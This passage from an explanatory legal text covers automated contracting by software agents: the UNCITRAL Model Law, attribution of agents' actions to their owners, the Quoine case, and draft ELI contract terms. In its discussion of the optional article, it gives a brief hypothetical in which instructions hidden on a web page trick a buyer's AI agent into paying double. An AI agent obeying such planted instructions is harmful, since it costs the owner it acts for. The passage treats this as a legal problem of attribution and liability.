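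The Singapore Court of Appeal treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge, so an owner can't avoid the problem by refusing to look. But that applies to an owner who suspects something, and an owner with ten thousand agents may have no particular reason to suspect any one deal.

### The Model Law on Automated Contracting

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, drafts laws that states can enact. It adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and in December the General Assembly recommended that all states consider it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators. The Model Law has no force of its own in a country that hasn't enacted it.

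Under the Model Law, a contract isn't invalid just because no person reviewed it, because its terms are in computer code, or because they depend on a changing source such as a market price. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. A can therefore hold B's owner to what B did without showing that the owner wanted or foresaw it. UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own and avoids calling their output "decisions".

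An optional article limits this. A party can't rely on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew, or should have known, that they didn't expect it. The article also covers interference by outsiders, which matters for agents that read web pages. If B hides instructions on a web page that trick A's agent into paying double, B can't enforce the price, because B knows that A's owner didn't expect this. B can probably enforce it if a stranger planted the instructions and B had no reason to notice.

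The result in Quoine might have been different under this article. The two customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. But the case would still have depended on whether B2C2 should have known this while its software was trading unattended. The drafters considered adding a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind from the design and use of its system, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

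The parties can also settle the matter themselves, because the article applies only if they haven't agreed otherwise. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms for this purpose, prepared for the European Law Institute, a body that proposes legal reforms. The institute had not approved the May 2026 draft.

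Quoine had tried something similar. It warned in a risk statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the trial judge held that the statement wasn't part of its contract with B2C2. A clear contract term that reversed any trade at more than ten times the market price would have undone all 13 trades. A program could apply such a term without having to determine what anyone knew, as long as its source for the market price was still working.
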